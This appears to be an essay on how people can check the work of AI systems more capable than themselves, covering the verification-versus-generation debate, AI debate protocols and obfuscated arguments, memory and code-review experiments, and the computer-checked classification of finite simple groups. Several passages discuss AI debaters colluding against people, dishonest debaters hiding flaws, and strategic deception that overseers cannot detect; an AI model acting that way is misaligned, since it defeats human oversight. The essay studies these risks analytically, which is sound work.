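Yudkowsky calls a related idea *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An amateur who plays chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing but cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, because an amateur who could predict them all would play just as well. People can therefore sometimes predict the outcome of a stronger player's actions better than the actions themselves. But to do this, they need to know what the player wants. If the grandmaster had taken a bribe to lose, the prediction would be wrong, and the amateur might not be able to tell from the moves. Similarly, people who cannot follow an AI system's plan need good evidence about its aims, and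 they cannot get that evidence just by studying the plan.

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for plans whose value depends on everything they cause, but much less so for outputs with an exact specification. A person can check a proof without predicting how an AI system will find it. How much this exception matters depends largely on whether proofs and verified programs could be powerful enough to have the kind of effect he has in mind, which he doubts.

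Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit.

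John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that this holds in general. He first argues, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that intuitions about easy checking come from problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that halts, but no one can verify in general whether a given program does. This is correct but seems weak as an argument about delegated work, because a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. One commenter's example of numbers with exactly two prime factors has the same weakness. Such numbers are easy to make and hard for others to recognise, but whoever makes one can hand over the factors.

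Wentworth makes a better argument in his later *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks most things in his house have avoidable flaws that he didn't notice when he bought them, so the makers had no reason to fix them. Someone who delegates work often doesn't know what to look for. Wentworth could not verify that a refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values even if it came with a mathematical proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones.

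Several commenters replied that he had misstated Christiano's view, which is that checking is *easier* than making, not that it is easy. A person who can't make a water bottle can still see whether one leaks. Another commenter pointed out that choosing a refrigerator isn't a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody has stated it as a computational problem. It lacks a specification, in the sense used earlier, and more computing power will not provide one.

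Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it and they cannot verify it, and he gave strategic deception as an example. This seems right. Christiano's comparison is good evidence that people can get useful work from systems more capable than themselves. But when a mistake could be catastrophic, people have to be able to do the check, and a check could be a thousand times easier than building the system and still be too hard.

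Whether checking is easier than solving also depends on the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher has an answer key or a programmer writes thorough tests. He also expects AI to improve fastest at tasks that are easy to verify. If so, AI's successes on those tasks will be a poor guide to how well people can check AI's other work.

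### Flaws that are easy to confirm

The discussion below *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* also contains a more hopeful reply to Wentworth. Telling whether a large program has a security flaw is extremely hard, because an attacker can hide one in a single place while the defender has to examine everything. But if someone points to a flaw, confirming it is usually easy, and if the explanation is too hard to follow, they can demonstrate the flaw by breaking in. In complexity terms, "this program has a flaw" has a certificate (a short proof that can be checked efficiently), even though "this program has no flaw" may not. People could therefore use AI systems to find flaws in the work of other AI systems.

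Wentworth objected that people would not notice flaws that are too subtle for them to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. The commenter replied that people can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common those are. The commenter had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. That is encouraging, but human contestants are a limited guide to what a much more capable system could hide.

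Another commenter pointed out that fixing one confirmed flaw after another never shows that none are left. A critic's silence is good evidence that there are no flaws only if the critic would have found and reported one. The method called debate is meant to ensure both.

### Debate as a proof system

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge who could not answer it alone decides who wins. They proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. The judge never has to examine the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point. The judge only has to answer ordinary questions, unlike the verifier in the example with *x* and *y*, so debate suits human judgement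 better.

The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts them all or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks only that step. If the computation has *s* steps, each with two inputs, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (single yes-or-no symbols), which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion.

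These results depend on strong assumptions, the most obvious being that Bob can always find the error. They also assume that the debaters compete. *AGI Ruin* objects that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate against people, perhaps by reasoning about each other's code. This would undermine debate more than it would undermine questioning two separate provers, because the theorem about separate provers holds even if they agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they can't share the questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even debaters who follow the rules honestly may disclose information that people didn't want revealed.

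### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption that Bob can find the error turned out to be a serious problem. Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

The number 8,633 shows how this is possible. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 leaves a remainder of 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that 8,633 is prime because no number from 2 to 46 divides it and no number from 47 to 92 does either. If both claims were true, 8,633 would be prime, because any factorisation would include a number no larger than 92. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but not which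 one.

With a number this small, the honest debater can simply look for the factor. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Always knowing which half to challenge would amount to factoring it. If the honest debater challenges the wrong half, everything the dishonest debater claims from then on is true. They didn't think this example would fool a judge, who could see that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they believed they could build similar arguments, without any obvious giveaway, for all the physics questions they had been studying.

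In this recipe, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has introduced many false claims that are hard to identify.

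An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one, because both can be long and depend on every step. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust only arguments short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make them fail. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate reaches only the complexity class MA instead of all of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a checker who can use random numbers.

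Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. An expert's concepts may lead quickly to an answer that would take a very long time to justify to a layperson.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

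*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. A simplified version of the debate goes as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
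3. Alice states whether Bob's earlier probability was too high or too low. She gains a reward if his new probabilities are inconsistent with the old one in the direction she named, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process with that.
5. In the last round the human judge settles a claim small enough to judge directly, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

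Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this in the next round, his estimate is off by about one percentage point. She cannot reliably identify an estimate as much too high or much too low, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

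The theorem needs two assumptions to guarantee that an honest Alice wins. She must know the answer to every subclaim she raises, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

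Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To remove the majority, flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times the debaters divide the question. Honesty is harder to train when this guaranteed reward is smaller. With *d* = 3, it is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

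On average, Bob can hold his own against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. He needs more computing power than she does, and the theorem's bound on the extra amount grows as 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only if Alice divides questions into a few parts at a time.

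The rules therefore reject some good arguments in order to protect people from bad ones. A correct mathematical proof is a typical unstable argument, since one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and use the new rules for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This sounds sensible, but many important arguments may be neither formal nor stable, and the researchers leave open how many questions have stable arguments. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they explain that an earlier proof of their theorem failed because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed.

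## Experiments on how much one person can hold and check

Debate depends on a human judge who can settle a claim if it is small enough. Psychologists have measured how many things one person can consider at once, and they usually find about four. Experts can fit much more information into each one than beginners can. People also overrate how well they understand what they are looking at, which may hinder checking more than limited memory does.

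### Working memory

*Working memory* holds information while a person is using it. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected measurements of how many items people can repeat after hearing them once. People could repeat about nine binary digits (0s and 1s), seven ordinary digits or five one-syllable words.

These numbers are surprisingly similar, given that the items carry very different amounts of information. Nine binary digits carry nine bits. Picking out one word from a list of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no choices, so each word carries about ten bits and five words carry about 50. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of items rather than the amount of information, and he called the items *chunks*.

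A person can therefore remember more by putting more into each chunk. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits. In groups of three, for example, 000 becomes 0, 001 becomes 1, and so on up to 111, which becomes 7. The 18 digits 101000100111001110 become 504716, which most people can remember. Smith tested 20 people, who had five or ten minutes to learn a scheme. All the schemes helped, but less than he expected, apparently because people lost part of the next group while translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

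Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was only a coincidence, and later work supports a lower figure. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued from a wide range of data that the real limit is three to five chunks. People can often repeat more than that by using tricks such as rehearsing the list silently. In 2009, Zhijian Chen and Cowan prevented rehearsal by having volunteers continually repeat the word "the". The volunteers then remembered only about three units, whether the units were single words or pairs they had learned beforehand. Cowan writes in *The Magical Mystery Four* that how much people can repeat depends on the task, while the capacity of the central store behind it is more constant.

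### Four variables at once

Remembering four things is easier than working out how they affect each other. Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested people's ability to work out such relationships in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics and graduate students to complete descriptions of bar graphs about everyday topics. The participants were used to interpreting this kind of data.

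One problem was about cakes. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. If this difference between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way. Each additional variable doubles the number of bars, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one.

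Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. The researchers also compared problems with the same number of bars, and found that the number of bars alone does not explain the decline. Two separate two-way interactions need eight bars, the same as one three-way interaction, but a person can work through the two-way interactions one at a time.

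Halford's remarks in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) suggest that someone who has to consider too many variables at work, perhaps while coordinating firefighters, may be unable to continue. Halford thinks it is more serious if the person simplifies the task by leaving something out and so makes the wrong decision. This second failure is worse for anyone who relies on a human checker, because the checker still gives an answer.

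Halford also said that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it", which goes well beyond the experiment. Mathematicians study spaces with any number of dimensions by using algebra instead of trying to picture them. Similarly, someone who can't grasp a five-way interaction can still calculate it. If each variable has two settings, they add 16 of the 32 values and subtract the other 16, using a simple rule to decide which to add. A person with a calculator can therefore check a claim about the size of the interaction without being able to hold the interaction in mind.

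The experiment is better evidence about comprehension without such aids. It suggests that even trained people will probably not directly grasp an interaction in which five parts of a design all affect each other at once, if nobody can split it into smaller pieces. Herbert Simon's modules help only where such a split is possible.

### What experts see

William Chase and Herbert Simon studied how expertise changes the limit on how much a person can hold in mind. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), they showed three players positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games. The players saw each position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Pieces from the same chunk usually followed each other within two seconds, so longer pauses indicated where one chunk ended and the next began.

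| Player | Pieces placed correctly | Chunks recalled | Pieces in the first chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Strong amateur | about 8 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Beginner | about 4 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master apparently had an ordinary memory but recognised familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. More than three-quarters of his chunks were of three types, such as a chain of pawns or a king in its usual castled position.

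Chase and Simon had expected better players to have larger chunks and the same number of them, but the master also recalled more chunks. They suggested that he might be organising chunks into larger structures, or filling in some pieces from his general knowledge of chess.

The result for random boards also needed correcting, since it came from one master, one amateur and one beginner. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compared the available experiments and found that the strongest group did better than the weakest on random boards in 12 of 13 cases. The advantage was small, as players with an extra 400 points on the chess rating scale recalled about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a board from a real game. Gobet and Simon think that masters know so many patterns that a few appear on random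 boards by chance.

They also list experiments that found the same basic relation between skill and meaningful material in other fields, including electronics and computer programs. An experienced programmer can presumably take in a standard loop or a familiar way of handling errors as one unit, which leaves room to think about how it connects to the rest of the program. This raises the single-mind limit considerably, but only for designs made of patterns the person has learned. An expert keeps most of this advantage when an AI system writes conventional code. If a search process produces a circuit with no familiar parts, the expert may be closer to a chess master looking at a random board, at least until people have studied enough such circuits to learn their patterns.

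### Thinking one understands

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. They called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People with this illusion may not ask for help because they don't realize they need it.

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

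1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of these items work, and rate themselves again.
4. They answer a question that requires a real understanding of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and give further ratings.

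People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. In two of the original studies, ratings fell by 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's second rating would be lower than about 69% of the first ratings. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with a total of 607 participants.

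Understanding a design means knowing its mechanism, which is the kind of knowledge people seem worst at judging in themselves. A cook who wrongly thinks he knows the procedure for making pasta soon finds out, but someone can use a zipper for decades without learning how its mechanism works.

Education doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not their ability to explain everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. This is a concern for expert review, because experts are asked to judge the topics on which they are prone to this mistake.

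More reflective people may overestimate their understanding somewhat less. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found a smaller illusion of understanding about commercial products among people who scored well on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In an experiment with 262 students, Gaviria and Corredor gave some participants harder memory tasks to do while they rated their understanding of historical events. The harder tasks had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory tasks had a larger illusion, but Gaviria and Corredor found this link only in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a proper test.

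The easiest remedy is part of the original procedure. Reviewers who have to write out how a design works, or predict the result of a change and then make the change, are likely to discover gaps in their understanding that rereading the design would not reveal.

### Reviewing code

Code review is a good way to test these ideas because experimenters can put faults into a program and count how many a reviewer finds. Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli did this in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019). They had 50 participants, mostly professional developers, each review one small and two larger changes to an open-source program, and they also measured each participant's working memory.

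Reviewers found a significantly larger share of the faults in the small change. Their working memory was almost unrelated to how well they found most kinds of faults, but moderately related to how well they found *delocalised* faults, which a reviewer can recognise only by combining information from several parts of the code. For example, one function might return a distance in metres while a function in another file treats it as feet, though each looks correct by itself.

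This is roughly what we would expect from the memory experiments. A moderate correlation among 50 people doesn't show that a larger working memory causes better reviews, and Baum and colleagues report that other factors influenced it. But the result would be hard to explain if memory didn't matter, since the correlation appeared mainly where a reviewer needs to hold several things in mind.

It also complicates the advice to divide large changes into small ones. Smaller changes help reviewers find faults that sit in one place. But if one reviewer gets the function that returns metres and another gets the function that expects feet, neither may notice the problem. The division is safe only if somebody has specified what passes between the parts, in this case the unit of distance, and each reviewer checks their part against that specification.

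### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

Programmers now spend much of their time reviewing code from AI systems instead of writing it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that this removes a safeguard. A programmer changing unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail, but a reviewer can approve a finished change that has passed its tests while wrongly believing that they understand it. Spinellis adds that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty, so its mistakes may be harder to spot than a colleague's.

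Spinellis gives no new data, but an experiment at Anthropic supports part of the argument. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used it scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who had written the code by hand, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. So people who got working code with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, which they would need to do to check such code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show how large the gap would be after months of work.

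Programmers can also misjudge how much AI has helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade 16 experienced developers to use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, yet afterwards estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, which are far more capable, but the mistaken estimate remains relevant because the developers were judging their own work on projects they knew well.

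Another possibility is to let an AI system do a first review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with or without an automatically generated review as a starting point. The experts agreed with most of the issues the AI system raised. With its help they found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. They also tended to look at the places the AI system had flagged and to search less elsewhere. A stronger AI reviewer would presumably find more of the serious faults itself. But if it misses one, the human may be less likely to find it than without the AI review, whereas the second reader in Dijkstra's calculation was supposed to catch faults independently of the first.

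None of these experiments compares how many faults people overlook in AI-written code and in human-written code of the same difficulty, which would be the most useful thing to know. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) weakens the skills that oversight requires. An overseer has to keep track of an agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions while judging whether its next step is safe. That is already about four things to keep in mind, before any of the details. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

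Their paper is a position paper, not an experiment, and some of the harms they describe depend on how companies design the work. They recommend deliberate pauses, rotating the people who oversee agents, and regular practice at doing the task by hand. These precautions seem sensible. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly predicts that easy access to search engines and AI will make people overrate their understanding even more, because they may mistake what they can look up for what they know. The prediction is plausible, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

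### Does greater ability raise the limit?

People differ in working memory and general ability, so the limits measured in these experiments vary from person to person. The best evidence on what people of very high ability achieve comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The study gave university entrance tests to children of about 12 and has followed them ever since. It used these harder tests because most children of that age in the top 1% of ability get full or nearly full marks on ordinary school tests, which therefore can't tell them apart.

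Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow used these data in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008). They followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. Those with higher mathematics scores before the age of 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults, even among people with the same level of degree, so extra years at university don't fully explain the difference. The result counts against the popular idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold.

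This is weaker evidence about why the scores predicted later achievement. The children who scored higher may also have been more interested in mathematics, or received more encouragement because of their scores. Still, a test at age 12 that predicts achievements in middle age measures something important, and ability is the most natural explanation for at least part of the result.

Patents and publications are also very poor measures of rigour. A patent examiner checks whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, but does not certify that it is free of dangerous faults. Journals publish papers that turn out to be wrong. A scientist who writes twenty papers is twice as productive as one who writes ten, but just as careless if 5% of each scientist's papers contain a serious error. To learn whether abler people are more rigorous, researchers would need to compare error rates on work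 of equal difficulty. Baum and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this than anything in the study of precocious youth, and it found a moderate relation for one type of fault.

How much a better memory would help also depends on the design. Suppose a design has a million parts, and a person can consider four units at a time. If every unit consists of four smaller ones, the design has ten levels. A person who can consider five units at a time could use a design with nine levels, so the gain is small. The gain is much larger when five parts interact in a way that nobody can break into smaller interactions, since the first person can't understand the interaction and the second perhaps can. A better memory therefore matters most for designs without good modules, such as many trained neural networks, but a design with thousands of parts that all interact would still be far too complex for either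 person to understand.

### The proposal to enhance people first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, want people to become more intelligent before anyone tries to build superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at almost every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international halt to developing more powerful AI, and they consider enhancing human intelligence one of the most promising ways to use the time a halt would provide.

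Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is mainly about judgement. They believe that the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone, so its makers can't learn from failures as engineers usually do, and need to know beforehand whether their plan will work. They think today's researchers are too easily persuaded by plans that won't. Sufficiently enhanced people might be able to tell which plans would work, and might solve technical problems that no one has solved so far.

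The experiments give their premise some support. People overrate their understanding, even in their own fields, and do not reliably notice when they have stopped considering everything relevant. It is much less clear whether more intelligence would fix this. Fernbach's result suggests that reflective people are somewhat better calibrated, while Fisher and Keil's suggests that knowing more about a subject can make people's calibration worse. Nobody can test people far more intelligent than any who have lived, so the proposal relies on extrapolating a trend that is uncertain even within the normal range of intelligence.

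A more practical objection is how long the proposal would take. A child conceived in 2027 using genetic selection would be about 25 in 2053. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why they want a halt first, but then the proposal works only if governments agree to the halt and maintain it for decades. Other methods, such as editing adults' genes or connecting brains to computers, would shorten the wait if they worked.

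The gains from selection may also be small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points on average with the technology of the time. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had earlier calculated, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 points if scientists could predict intelligence much better. That would be a large change for a population, but it would not produce people beyond the existing range unless parents or scientists repeated the selection over several generations.

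Enhanced people might also use their abilities to build AI faster, since greater intelligence doesn't by itself make anyone more cautious. Ordinary mistakes have simpler remedies, such as a second reader or a proof assistant.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about mistakes that these remedies don't address, such as a wrong specification or an assumption that everyone in the field shares. Adding readers who think alike would not help with those. A more intelligent person might notice the mistake, but so might a person of ordinary ability with different training, and no experiment has compared the two.

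## Human proofs too long for one reader, and the errors found in them

A few mathematical proofs are so long that probably nobody has read them from beginning to end. Mathematicians rely on them anyway because different people have checked different parts. A later computer check of every step reveals what those people missed, which gives a fairly direct measure of how rigorous a community can be when no member checks the whole proof. The best example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the longest such proof, which a computer first checked in full in October 2026.

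### What the classification states

A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each rotation has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians can break most finite groups down into smaller ones, much as they can factor most whole numbers into primes. The cube's rotations break down into three groups of two elements and one group of three, just as 24 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a group that does not break down, which mathematicians call a *simple* group.

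The classification is a list of all the finite simple groups. As Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) sets it out, the list contains:

- the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- the alternating groups on five or more symbols, each made up of the rearrangements that take an even number of swaps
- sixteen infinite families of *groups of Lie type*, which mathematicians construct over finite number systems
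- 26 *sporadic* groups that fit into no family, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements and goes by the name of the Monster.

Much of the difficulty was in proving that nothing is missing. The proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. At ten pages a day, one person could read it in about four years, so length alone doesn't make that impossible. But Ronald Solomon, who spent his career studying the proof, told Scientific American in 2015, "I don't know that anyone has read everything."

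In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University proposed a 16-step plan for proving the classification of finite simple groups. He declared the proof finished in 1981, but a part of about 800 pages, on what group theorists call *quasithin* groups, had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. The proof still omitted another case, which Harada and Solomon later supplied, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *FormaTheoria*.

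Mathematicians therefore spent over twenty years citing a theorem that nobody had fully proved, and some of them had doubts. In an extract in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher calls the argument "not an ordinary proof" because of its length and complexity, and says it was a bit controversial even in the eighties.

### Losing the people who understood it

By 2015, Solomon, Smith, Aschbacher and Richard Lyons were possibly the only living people who understood the proof, according to Scientific American. They were between 66 and 71 years old, and Smith said they could die, retire or forget.

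Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon started to rewrite the proof in 1982, hoping to reduce it to 3,000 or 4,000 well-organised pages. Gorenstein died in 1992. By 2015 the project had produced six of an expected ten or eleven volumes, and a seventh was nearly ready. Lyons and Solomon had recruited a few younger colleagues but had trouble finding more, because many young mathematicians saw the theorem as already done.

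The classification is an example of a design that a group of mathematicians could understand, although perhaps no individual did. It also shows that a group can lose its understanding even while every page of the proof is still in the library. The philosophical paper *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021) discusses a property of proofs that makes this loss serious. Kenny Easwaran calls a proof *convertible* if people could trace any counterexample to the theorem back to the step that failed. A counterexample to the classification would be a new simple group, and to find the faulty step, somebody would have to know how 15,000 pages fit together.

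### What the computer check found

Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced a formal proof in Lean of about 43.1 million lines. They followed the original proof rather than the unfinished rewrite. Most of the problems they found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. But 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve before it could complete the proof. Bernstein describes Axiom's findings as counterexamples to more than 30 published claims in *Proof errors*, his list of mistakes in published proofs. If so, most of the 34 were false statements rather than just gaps.

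The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key component of the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains what "unbalanced" means:

1. For any group *G*, let O(*G*) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (Normal subgroups are the smaller groups that mathematicians use to break a group down.)
2. Choose an element *t* that undoes itself when repeated, as a half turn does.
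3. Collect all the elements that commute with *t*, which means that doing them before *t* or after it gives the same result. These elements form a group *C*.
4. *G* is unbalanced if, for some choice of *t*, O(*C*) is not part of O(*G*).

The alternating group on seven symbols is unbalanced. Let *t* swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Rotating 5, 6 and 7 in a circle commutes with *t*, and the three rotations, including the one that moves nothing, make up O(*C*). But the group is simple, so O(*G*) contains only the transformation that moves nothing.

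The theorem classifies all unbalanced groups. Its 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples 40 years later. The theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it another way. Natalia Samoilova (2026) reports on the Russian science site N + 1 that group theorists familiar with the original proof took part in the project. It's therefore unclear how the project would have gone if Axiom had started after they had all died.

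Lean's kernel has checked this proof, but people have not checked everything in the statement it proves. Human experts have carefully reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. But Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement takes them from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Kevin Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and he writes on Xena that the existence of Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

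A formal proof of the theorem would rule out some errors in its definitions. If the definition meant to describe the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But the kernel could still accept a proof if a definition accidentally admitted too many groups, because that would only make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

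Comparing independently written definitions would help with this. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the classification in Lean without the proofs. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) describes a public collection of fourteen sporadic groups for which the kernel has checked how many elements each group has and that it is simple. It also suggests proving that differently constructed versions of the same group agree. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant predicted that defining the sporadic groups would be easy but getting humans to formalize the proof would be hopeless. The prediction about the proof looks very good after Axiom's 24 days. The participant may also be right that the definitions are easy to write, but someone still has to read them.

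### Proofs that needed a computer from the start

The classification is hard to check because its human-written proof is so long. Calculations that no person could do by hand make two other famous proofs hard to check.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood refuted it more than a decade later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by having a computer check a huge number of cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician can look over all of it and so come to know the conclusion. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* points out that the classification of finite simple groups raises much the same difficulty, though people wrote its proof without a computer.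 Nobody formally verified the four-colour theorem until 2005, according to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

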